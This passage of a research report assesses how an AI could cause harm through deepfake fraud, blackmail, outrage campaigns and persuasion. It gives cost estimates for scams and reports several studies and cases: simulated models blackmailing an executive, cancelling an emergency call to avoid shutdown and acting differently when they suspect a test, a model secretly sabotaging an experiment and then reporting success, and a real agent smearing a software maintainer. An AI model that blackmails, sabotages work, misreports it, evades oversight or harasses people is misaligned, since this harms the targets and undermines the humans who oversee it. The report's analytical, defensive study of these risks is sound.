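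The test had few listeners and only four speakers, so the result suggests that the listeners could not tell the difference, rather than that people are reliably wrong. The clips lasted 10 to 15 seconds and used stock voices. Recognising a fake of one's own boss is a different task, because the listener knows how the boss normally sounds.

### Arup and the FBI's figures

The best-known fraud of that kind took place in early 2024 at Arup, a British engineering company. An employee in its Hong Kong office suspected phishing after receiving a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee then joined a video call in which everyone else was a deepfake, made to look and sound like the financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud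 only after checking with head office.

This was organisational harm, though Arup said it did not affect the company's financial stability. It was also misuse, because human criminals chose the victim and arranged the accounts. Hong Kong police thought the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings. If so, the deepfakes did not have to hold a real conversation. The AI only had to overcome the doubts of one employee who had the authority to move money.

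AI-related crime accounted for nearly $893 million of the losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025, or about 4% of the total. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, and that the FBI warned its AI figures could be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and the trials suggest that many would not. However, the FBI's label covers any crime that involved AI, so the thieves might have succeeded without it.

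### The income from a million emails

The results of the trials can be combined into a rough estimate of what an AI could earn:

losses = messages sent × share delivered × share who click × share of clicks that lead to a payment × average loss

The table applies this to a million emails of three kinds. The click rates come from the German trial. The other inputs marked as borrowed come from Heiding and colleagues. For lack of anything better, they used a figure from ordinary online marketing for the share of clicks that lead to a payment. Their average loss is an industry estimate. The share of emails delivered is a guess.

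| | Personalised by AI | Personalised by a human | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent (assumed) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share delivered (assumed) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of recipients who click (measured) | 10.4% | 24.2% | 4.1% |
| Share of clicks that lead to a payment (borrowed) | 2.35% | 2.35% | 2.35% |
| Average loss (borrowed) | $136 | $136 | $136 |
| Victims | 1,220 | 2,840 | 480 |
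| Total losses | $166,000 | $387,000 | $66,000 |
| Cost per target | $0.05 | $0.65 | $0.01 |
| Total cost | $50,000 | $650,000 | $10,000 |
| Income before laundering | $116,000 | –$263,000 | $56,000 |

For the AI, running the models costs four cents per target, and the web addresses that the emails come from cost one cent. For the human, the cost per target is seven minutes of work at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used, plus the same cent for web addresses.

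AI changes cost more than any other factor. A human deceives more than twice as many people as AI does but costs 13 times as much, and one person would need about 58 years of full-time work to produce a million emails. With AI, mass personalisation makes a modest profit instead of a loss. That profit is only about twice that of crude spam, though, and causing $1 billion in losses this way would take about six billion emails, or roughly three for every four people alive.

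A long confidence scam has a much higher average loss. Suppose that an AI sends a billion opening messages, half of them arrive, and one recipient in a hundred is drawn into a month-long conversation, making five million conversations. If one in 200 ends in a payment, the success rate assumed in the earlier example, there are 25,000 victims. Romance fraud costs about $40,000 per complaint in the FBI's figures, so these victims would lose $1 billion. At an assumed $10 per conversation and five cents per opening message, the AI would spend $100 million. Doing the same over a year would take about 14,000 human scammers, each handling 30 chats at a time.

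The FBI received 23,159 complaints of romance and confidence fraud in 2025. To carry out such an operation, one AI would have to deceive slightly more people than that.

### Filters, banks and laundering

Filters can stop a campaign at delivery, its first step. Sending a billion opening messages takes a great many accounts, and platforms can delete those that write to thousands of strangers. The content of the messages helps defenders much less. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations through three commercial content filters, and no filter correctly identified any of them, because the messages were friendly. One of the same filters caught nearly 98% of tax scams, which are full of threats.

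Banks affect the losses more than the AI's persuasiveness does. In the table, raising the click rate from 10.4% to the 54% of the 2024 trial would multiply the losses by about five. If banks blocked nine payments in ten, the losses would fall by a factor of ten. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in the seniors' trial told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

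Banks can do less when the victim is determined to pay or moves the money outside the banking system. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. In about 725 other cases, scammers persuaded people to hand cash or precious metals to a courier, with losses of $311.8 million. An AI limited to remote means would have to hire a courier to steal this way.

The scammer then has to launder the money, that is, move it around until nobody can trace it to the crime. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, so this step is feasible. But the syndicates have staff for it and protection from local officials. An AI would have to build up similar contacts or pay someone who had them, and a launderer who kept the money would have little to fear from an AI,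 which has no body. Laundering fees and theft by partners would reduce the AI's income but not the victims' losses, so an AI could do a lot of harm by fraud and still end up with little to spend.

### What stolen money would buy

Fraud already harms organisations, and the AI in the Arup case did not need to be autonomous or even very clever. To do the same without human criminals, an AI would have to carry out the whole crime, from choosing the company to collecting the money, and no published trial has tested whether one can.

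A misaligned AI would mostly use money to get the computers and helpers in Karnofsky's argument. Czybik and colleagues assumed a price of $2 an hour for the graphics processor they used to generate their emails. At that price, $25 million would rent about 1,400 such processors for a year. That processor ran only small models, so the same money would run far fewer copies of a leading model. The money could instead pay about 360 people the average American wage for a year. Either use would create records, and a cloud company or an employee could start asking questions.

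Counted together, losses from fraud are already a national problem, and they may be far larger than the FBI's total. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate that true losses in 2025 were $148.2 billion, about seven times what victims reported to the FBI. The Federation's figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to be the FBI's number scaled up rather than independent evidence that AI fraud is common.

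A single AI could reach $1 billion with far fewer victims if it defrauded companies. It would need forty frauds the size of Arup's, or about 8,000 at the FBI's average loss for business email compromise, about $123,000. The second figure is roughly a third of the number of such complaints in 2025. The larger frauds would be harder to repeat, because finance departments would hear of the first few and start confirming requests by phone before they paid. The smaller ones would attract less attention, but each would need its own research and a bank account that nobody had yet flagged.

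Even then, $1 billion spread over 8,000 companies would hardly disturb a country that may be losing $148 billion a year to the same kinds of crime. To do national harm as the Jaguar Land Rover attack did, an AI's fraud would have to disrupt something many other people depend on. It might, for instance, take so much from one bank's customers in a few days that its other customers rushed to withdraw their savings. That would require fraud on an enormous scale in a very short time, which would cause the kind of sudden rise in suspicious payments that banks look for.

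## Blackmail: a simulated executive and real deepfake extortion

Unlike the fraud trials, which measured how well AI deceives people when researchers tell it to, the best-known work on AI blackmail tested whether models would threaten someone without being told to. It provides little evidence of whether the threats would have worked, because the victim was fictional. That evidence comes from human criminals, who already extort people with fabricated images.

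### The executive at Summit Bridge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025. For the test, it invented a firm called Summit Bridge and gave an AI model the role of "Alex", an agent that read all the firm's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex also had the goal of serving American interests.

The model read in emails that the firm was adopting a more global outlook. Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, was going to wipe Alex that afternoon and install a system with that outlook. Other emails showed that Kyle, who was married, was having an affair. The model could accept the shutdown, argue against it or use the affair against Kyle. Its instructions did not suggest blackmail.

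In an early run, Claude Opus 4 threatened to tell Kyle's wife and superiors about his affair, writing, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." Some models exposed the affair instead of threatening to. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once sent Kyle's wife a message disguised as an automated security alert, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once wrote to every employee.

Anthropic tested 16 models, with 100 runs each. The table shows how often nine of them used blackmail in the main version and in a second version where Alex had no set goal and the new system had the same priorities as the old one.

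| Model | Clash of goals and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle only when its goal was at stake, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so almost as often just to avoid replacement. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a clash of goals. Explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, along with two other prohibitions, lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

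Anthropic also tried a more far-fetched version in which Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models with reported results cancelled the call in more than half of their runs. A remote-only AI can evidently kill someone if people have given it control of a system that person's life depends on, though Anthropic says nobody should set up a model this way.

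In another variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to work out whether it was in a test or in real use before acting. In 500 runs, it said the situation was real 21.4% of the time and a test 64.8% of the time. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

The model appears to behave better when it thinks someone is watching, but the runs were grouped by the model's own verdicts. The same reasoning may have led it both to take the story seriously and to make the threat. Anthropic also points out that a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drives its behaviour. Just raising the question seems to have greatly reduced blackmail, because even if every run without a verdict ended in blackmail, the overall rate would be about 30%, far below the rates in the table.

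### A scenario with few ways out

Anthropic deliberately closed off the alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The blogger thezvi's post *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes the lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, as saying the team had worked through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude. The 96% blackmail rate therefore depends as much on the scenario's design as on the model.

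Critics also argued that the model was in effect finishing a story. Language models learn to continue text in a fitting way, and blackmail is an obvious next step in a story with a secret affair, a deadline and a machine facing shutdown. Anthropic concedes part of this, saying that placing so many important facts side by side may have inclined the models to use them all.

The writer Nostalgebraist called this line of research "deeply, offensively unserious", then rewrote the scenario to make it more like ordinary office life. Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to avoid replacement, which Nostalgebraist found more alarming than Anthropic's own results, but blackmail became rare, occurring in one of 30 runs. In one of the rewritten versions, the scheming stopped when Nostalgebraist removed an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing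 its goals. Lynch said the blackmail in Anthropic's original scenario continued without that instruction.

Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied, in an exchange with Nostalgebraist, that the experiment was a search for situations in which safety training fails. Claude should not blackmail people even in an implausible story, but it did. Prompts tuned on Claude also worked unchanged on other companies' models, so a quirk of one company's training is an unlikely explanation. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later said the exercise was also meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

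The experiment shows that a model given a harmless task can choose blackmail without being asked to. We can't infer from it how often this would happen in a real office, where an agent can usually complain to someone or wait. When Anthropic published the results, it knew of no such case in real use.

### Newer models

Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% on these tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the original behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, with no examples in which the model used tools such as email. They think that in the unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had learned from the internet about how an AI in a story behaves. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

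Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model refusing to misbehave in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the model was refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice, worked equally well. These conversations looked nothing like the tests, so the improvement is less likely to be a memorised answer. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

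A model trained on scenarios much like the blackmail test can pass it and still be badly aligned elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, reached a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say that even Opus 4.5's score is no guarantee, since their tests cover a limited set of situations. They studied only Claude models, so their results don't show whether other companies have fixed the problem.

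Some evidence also suggests that the 0% blackmail rate depends on the model recognising a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, cite work in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of suspecting an evaluation, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. This is better evidence than the earlier comparison of "real" and "test" runs, because the researchers changed the model's state themselves. A rate of 7% is still far below the 79% that the previous Sonnet model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached in the main version in 2025.

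Lynch and colleagues also looked for new failures in simulated workplaces, and found that some models resist in less conspicuous ways than blackmail. Secret sabotage could do more damage than a threat, because a threat alerts its victim. In one scenario, managers have overruled an AI research agent's objection to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one run, it replaced the key data with zeros, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead questioned it directly. Of the other eleven models, one secretly sabotaged the work once and the rest never did. The researchers had developed the scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the comparison is unfair to that model.

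### Sextortion and synthetic images

Sextortion means threatening to share sexual images of someone unless they pay, send more images or do something else. IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about it in 2025. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, received more than 50,000 that year in which the blackmailer wanted money from a child or teenager, up from more than 36,000 the year before (NCMEC, 2026). Policing Insight describes a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which one adult in seven had experienced sextortion.

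The share that involves synthetic images is much less certain. The FBI's figures link about 2% of extortion complaints to AI (1,764 of 89,129), but they cover every kind of extortion, and victims may not know that a picture is fake. In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves to a helpline run by the charity Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to remove such images online. Children believed the image was fake in 420 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025 (CADE Project, *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, 2026). These counts include images altered without AI and are not limited to blackmail.

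Another set of British figures covers blackmail but not fakery. According to IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'*, 34% of the reports in which analysts confirmed illegal images in 2025 involved sextortion, up from 23% in 2024. The two sets can't be safely combined, because nobody has published how far they overlap. Interpol, in a report quoted by ThePrint, thinks AI has probably helped cause the recent surge by making sextortion easier. It mentions invented personas and scripted conversation as well as deepfake images, so AI may contribute more by finding and befriending victims than by forging pictures of them.

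Most extortion brings in little money. Extortion losses in the FBI's figures came to $122.5 million for 2025, or about $1,400 per complaint, roughly a fifteenth of the average for all internet crime. These losses are a poor measure of what victims suffer, particularly when they are children. But blackmail would probably be a slow way for a misaligned AI to get rich, and would be useful mainly for making particular people do particular things.

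### Why a false threat can work

A fabricated picture can be used for blackmail even though the victim knows it is fake. Proof that it is fake usually comes after the picture has been sent out, and reaches fewer people. Even those who believe the denial will have seen the picture. A teenager who wants help may also have to show it to a parent first. In other sextortion cases described by IC3, a stranger begins by claiming to already have a revealing picture, and anyone who has ever sent one has reason to fear that the claim is true.

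A simple calculation shows what the blackmailer needs. For a victim who thinks only about costs:

most the victim will pay = (chance of release after refusing − chance of release after paying) × harm from release

Suppose that releasing a picture would do $50,000 of harm to someone's career, and that the chance of release is 60% if they refuse to pay and 40% if they pay. Paying reduces the expected harm by $10,000, so it makes sense to pay up to that amount. If the picture is fake and denial would halve the harm, the limit falls to $5,000, which is still worth demanding for a blackmailer.

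Real victims rarely have time for such calculations. Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025) reports that NCMEC noticed in late 2023 that the blackmail of children, which had once taken days or even years, was getting much faster. This gives victims less chance to ask somebody for advice.

Easily made fakes also weaken blackmail. If everyone knows that a convincing video takes minutes to make, a person caught in a genuine one can call it a fake. Paying also protects the victim less, because the blackmailer or anyone else can make another picture the next day. If the chance of release after paying rose from 40% to 55% in the example, the victim of the fake would have reason to pay only $1,250. NCMEC already warns that paying rarely stops the blackmail, and as more people learn this, victims should become less willing to pay.

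Deniability helps a victim most against pictures and recordings. It would have done little for Kyle, since the emails were on his employer's server and the other person in the affair could confirm them. Bank records and medical files are also hard to dismiss, because somebody else holds a copy. Even a false accusation may be enough to coerce a public official if it would lead to months of investigation. An AI trying to coerce an official would still do better with a genuine document than with a fake picture, but it would have to find one.

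### Coercing an engineer or an official

To cause national harm through blackmail, an AI would need a victim with unusual power, such as an engineer with access to a power company's control systems or an official who can block an investigation. It would have to find or make something to threaten the victim with, convince them the threat was real, keep them quiet, and often make them comply more than once.

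Experiments have shown the first step only under easy conditions. In the Summit Bridge simulation, the researchers had put the affair among a small number of emails. A real inbox may hold years of messages with no secret in them, or one that only a colleague would understand. In a scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. That was misuse in a simulation, but the model did find usable material in an organisation's records. Criminals have shown that making a fake is easier.

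Models can also write threats. These experiments didn't measure how a real person would respond to one, and an ethics board would be unlikely to allow such a test. Sextortion by humans shows that threats from anonymous strangers can work, at least on frightened people and for fairly small sums. An AI has no fear of prison, which might make its threats more believable. But an AI that threatens its own operator gives that operator a strong reason to switch it off, so it would have to hide that it was an AI or already have copies running where the operator couldn't reach them.

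It is harder to keep the victim silent. IC3 says that shame and fear often stop young victims from asking for help. An engineer at a power company is an adult who can call a security department, and the company has a strong interest in forgiving an affair if the alternative is sabotage. The risk of being reported also limits the usefulness of scale, which makes AI so effective at fraud. A scammer can ignore a thousand people who don't reply, but if an AI threatened 100 engineers at one company and each had an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them would do so is about one in five billion. A careful AI would have to choose one or two people, and it might misjudge them.

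Human criminals use a victim's compliance as leverage for further demands. In the cases IC3 describes, they use the first pictures to force the victim to make more. An AI could do the same to an engineer. Someone who hands over a password to suppress a fake video has done something wrong, and the AI could threaten to reveal that instead. But each new demand also gives the victim another chance to confess. If the chance of a confession is 10% each time, the chance that the secret survives ten demands is only about 35%. No experiment has tested whether an AI could keep blackmailing a real person for months.

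One act, such as opening a connection to a control system, might be enough for some purposes. Companies can guard against this by requiring two people to approve dangerous changes. If one engineer in 20 would give in to blackmail, and the two decide independently, both would give in about once in 400 attempts. The harm would then depend on what the AI could do with the access.

An AI might also get an insider's help without threats. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 believed its company was publishing a misleading safety claim. After the company blocked the AI's messages to outsiders, the AI turned to a nervous junior researcher. It gave her evidence, told her researchers elsewhere were relying on the claim, and helped her write a post raising the matter outside the company. It also repeatedly warned her of the risk to her job and said she did not have to act.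 Another AI played the researcher, so the test can't show that a human would have agreed. But someone who believes they are doing the right thing has much less reason to report the AI than someone it is blackmailing.

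## An AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer, February 2026

The victims in the blackmail tests were fictional, but in February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun put pressure on a real person, Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free code library for drawing charts, and helps decide what code goes into it. After he turned down a small change the agent offered, it had no secret to threaten him with and instead accused him in public. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series of four blog posts, is the fullest account of what followed.

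### OpenClaw

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a computer. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, the developer Peter Steinberger built it as a weekend project in November 2025 to let people instruct their computers through WhatsApp or Telegram. It became very popular at the end of January 2026, about two weeks before the attack.

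Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an OpenClaw agent can act without being prompted. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) describes the text files that make this possible. One lists tasks for the agent to check periodically, and others hold its name, tone and memory of recent days. A file called SOUL.md sets out its personality, and the agent can rewrite this file. The software runs on the owner's machine and can use a model from any company, so, as Shambaugh points out, no central authority can switch these agents off.

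Many of the agents also joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that an agent that joins receives an instruction to fetch a file from the site every 30 minutes and follow the directions in it. Moltbook could therefore influence an agent without the agent's owner noticing.

### The closed request

On 10 February, MJ Rathbun submitted its change on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The change replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three places. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a copy of the request, shows that the agent took its figures for the speedup, 24% and 36%, from matplotlib's description of the task.

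Shambaugh had found the improvement, measured it and written that description. He could have made the change himself in less time, but had left it for a beginner to learn from. Matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month, was also receiving so much poor AI-written code that it required each change to have a human who understood it. Shambaugh closed the request with a short comment that the task was for human contributors.

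The agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. Within hours it had published a 1,100-word article on its blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it under the closed request. The article accused Shambaugh of prejudice. It claimed that he feared AI would make him worthless and was protecting his "little fiefdom".

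A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), described the article as a "counterattack" and summed up the article's charge of hypocrisy, which was that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but refused the agent's 36%. Shambaugh had measured the 36% speed-up. The post listed "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. Its next steps included watching for Shambaugh's response and possibly appealing to the other maintainers.

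The agent later apologised under the request and on its blog. It left the accusation online and kept offering code to other projects.

### The operator's account

About a week after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and told Shambaugh that MJ Rathbun was a "social experiment" to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and it switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything it did.

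The operator said they had given the agent very little guidance, mostly in messages of a few words such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the article or reading it before it was published. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator replied that it should act more professionally. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. The agent stopped being active on GitHub around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

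The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It included the line "Don't stand down" and instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you", and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because it contained none of the elaborate tricks people usually need to get round a model's safety training.

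It is unclear who wrote which lines of the file. Some contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human wrote them, while others read like AI text. The operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added or changed, and said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The operator may have set up a combative agent, or the agent may have made itself more combative by editing the file.

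### Autonomous or directed

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

The 5% figure seems about right. Shambaugh showed from the agent's GitHub records that it was active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the article eight hours in. It also did its research and wrote two long posts faster than a person could have by hand. Willison, who wrote about the case on 12 February, thought that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account was running on OpenClaw.

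These records can't rule out a short order from the operator, who could have sent one at any time. The agent's later behaviour is better evidence against an order. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for an operator using it to stir up trouble. There was also little reason to expect a quarrel over three lines of code to become famous.

But the operator is anonymous, has an obvious reason to play down their part, and may have invented the file. No outsider has seen a log of their messages to the agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, written before the operator came forward, concluded that there was no way to know whether the agent had acted alone. Such doubts were reasonable at the time. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.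 A reader of his blog also found the agent's article attacking Shambaugh too different in tone from its earlier posts, and suspected that the operator was playing a role through the agent.

Probably nobody ordered the attack. It is harder to say whether the agent was misaligned, because that depends on whether its operator would have rejected what it did. The operator told the agent to respond however it wanted, rebuked it only mildly for the smear and left it running, which is not a firm rejection. The case suggests that an unsupervised model with a combative personality may attack a person who gets in its way. It is much weaker evidence of how a model with a neutral personality would behave, and because the agent switched between models, it is hard to blame any one of them.

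At least one other agent has reacted to a refusal in a similar way. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reported that after Wikipedia's editors banned the agent from contributing, it wrote several blog posts complaining about them. It is not known how common this behavior is. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents.

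### What the attack achieved

The attack did not get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the gain in speed varied too much from one machine to another to be worthwhile, so they would have refused the code from a human too. The harm fell on one person, Shambaugh, and by his account it was bearable.

In his first post, Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual". In his second, he wrote that it had been effective, because about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. Most of the supportive comments came from places where someone had linked directly to the agent's article, so readers saw its version first. His count was informal, and people who comment on such disputes are not a random sample. Still, persuading a quarter of them was a good result for an unknown blog with a weak case.

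Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He knew from the start that the author was an AI agent, so he did not have to fear that an obsessive stranger would turn up at his house. He had already removed his personal details from the companies that sell them. He also had the time and skill to publish his own version quickly, and it reached a large audience because an attack by an AI was news. The victim of an agent that passed for a human would not have had that audience, although the agent's complaint might also have attracted no more attention than any other argument between programmers.

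The affair also led to false statements about Shambaugh in a much bigger publication, the technology site Ars Technica. On 13 February, it published an article about the attack that quoted him as saying things he had never said or written. The site took the article down the same day, and two days later its editor admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations. According to 404 Media, the reporter responsible said he had been ill and had mistaken a ChatGPT paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for the original. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site later dismissed the reporter.

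MJ Rathbun had no part in this error, and the invented quotations were not hostile to Shambaugh. But they made it more plausible that, as he feared, an employer might someday ask a chatbot about him and be given the agent's accusations as fact. The agent's second post was still online in late March.

### What a campaign of outrage would need

A campaign big enough to remove an official, close a project or start violence would need far more than one blog. It would need many accounts that seemed to belong to unconnected people, a true or plausible grievance, people or recommendation systems to spread the grievance, and good timing.

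How much of each it would need depends on the target. A small volunteer project may close if one exhausted maintainer gives up, so a few weeks of abuse could be enough. Officials usually lose their jobs when a handful of superiors decide that keeping them causes too much trouble, so the outrage has to look widespread to those superiors. Violence can start with a few people out of millions, so a campaign might cause it even if almost everyone else is unmoved.

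A simple formula shows why spreading matters more than the number of accounts. Suppose that each person who sees the accusation brings it to *r* others on average. If *r* is below 1:

people reached = accounts × people each account reaches directly ÷ (1 − *r*)

If 10,000 false accounts each reach 50 people, they reach 500,000 directly. With *r* at 0.5, the total is a million, and with *r* at 0.9 it is five million. Deleting nine-tenths of the false accounts at the start would cut both totals by nine-tenths, but it would do little against outrage that real people were already spreading. Once *r* is above 1, the outrage grows on its own until it runs out of people who care. Adding accounts increases only the direct reach, but a stronger grievance, a recommendation system that promotes the posts or a tense moment can raise *r*.

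Finding a grievance is probably the easiest part of such an attack for an AI. MJ Rathbun built its accusation largely on facts, but it invented Shambaugh's motives. Shambaugh had closed the request because an AI made it, and matplotlib had accepted similar work from him. Most people with a long public record have done something a hostile writer could present the same way, and an AI can search thousands of such records for little money.

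Accounts are also easy to create in large numbers where nobody checks them. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 people owned all of Moltbook's agents, an average of 88 each. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts because the site set no limit. Networks meant for humans have more reason to check accounts, and a new account with no followers has hardly any readers.

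Making fake accounts credible is harder. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Platforms usually find coordinated accounts by looking for ones that behave suspiciously alike, so a swarm could avoid detection by varying its style and posting times.

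A swarm could make a fringe opinion look like the majority's, and people tend to adjust their views to what they think others believe. It could also harass a politician or journalist with thousands of critics who seem unconnected. The target might leave public life before anyone discovers that the critics are fake. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and expect them mainly where platforms reward attention more than authenticity.

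Even in software disputes, it matters how many people seem to be on a side, and sock puppet accounts have pressured another maintainer. MJ Rathbun used only one identity, which was openly an AI's, so this case gives no evidence about whether an agent could maintain many false identities.

### The reach of known operations

Real influence operations have often had trouble finding an audience. In 2016, Russia's state-backed Internet Research Agency used false Twitter accounts to try to influence American politics. Schroeder and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

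They caution that the Agency also wanted to spread doubt and distrust, which those measures would miss, and that it could produce and test only as much as its human staff had time for. AI removes much of that limit. But if most posts reach the same small group, producing a hundred times as many may mainly annoy that group. The result is less reassuring about violence, because an average across all users could hide a large effect on a few.

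The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has an even smaller human audience. It copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few visitors. Schroeder and colleagues think the network is aimed mainly at the programs that collect text for training language models, so that chatbots will later repeat its claims. That would let it reach people without persuading anyone to share anything. The low traffic is good evidence that the network's direct reach is small, but it doesn't show how often chatbots repeat its claims.

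Influence operations often pay to reach a human audience. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Africa, describes false accounts working alongside paid influencers, political consultancies, fake news sites and local recruits. It also warns against calling every such operation a swarm, because people who use AI to run many accounts are still in control of them. An AI acting on its own would have to hire similar helpers or spend months building a following. The large experiments on AI persuasion measure how far one conversation can change a person's mind, but a campaign also has to get people to start reading and to pass the message on.

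An AI can meet the timing requirement by watching the news around the clock and waiting for a scandal, an election or a riot. MJ Rathbun happened to attack when programmers were already arguing about AI-written code, which probably won it some of its supporters. Joining a real quarrel also makes an AI harder to catch, because genuine public anger comes in sudden bursts too, and a platform that deletes too many accounts will silence real people.

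Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for signs of coordination and to let outsiders audit the results. They doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because false accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. Such monitoring would not have caught MJ Rathbun, a single account posting under its own name. To do harm on a national scale, an AI would need either thousands of accounts that survived these checks long enough to gain real followers, or a few influential people willing to repeat its accusation. The second would take much less computing power, and the platform would see only real people saying what they believed.

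## Changing political opinions and actions: the large persuasion experiments

Participants in most AI persuasion experiments have already agreed to talk to an AI whose task is to change their minds, unlike the targets of an outrage campaign.

The experiments mostly follow the same plan. People who take online surveys for money rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages with an AI that argues for one side, usually for about ten minutes, and rate the statement again. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end, in percentage points (pp). An effect of 10 pp means the average rating moved ten points along the scale, not that one person in ten changed sides.

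As in the phishing trials, the researchers gave the AI its aim, so the results mainly show what the AI can do and are little evidence of what it would try to do without being told.

### More facts and more errors

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these projects, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments in Britain, they collected 76,977 responses from people who had talked with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues.

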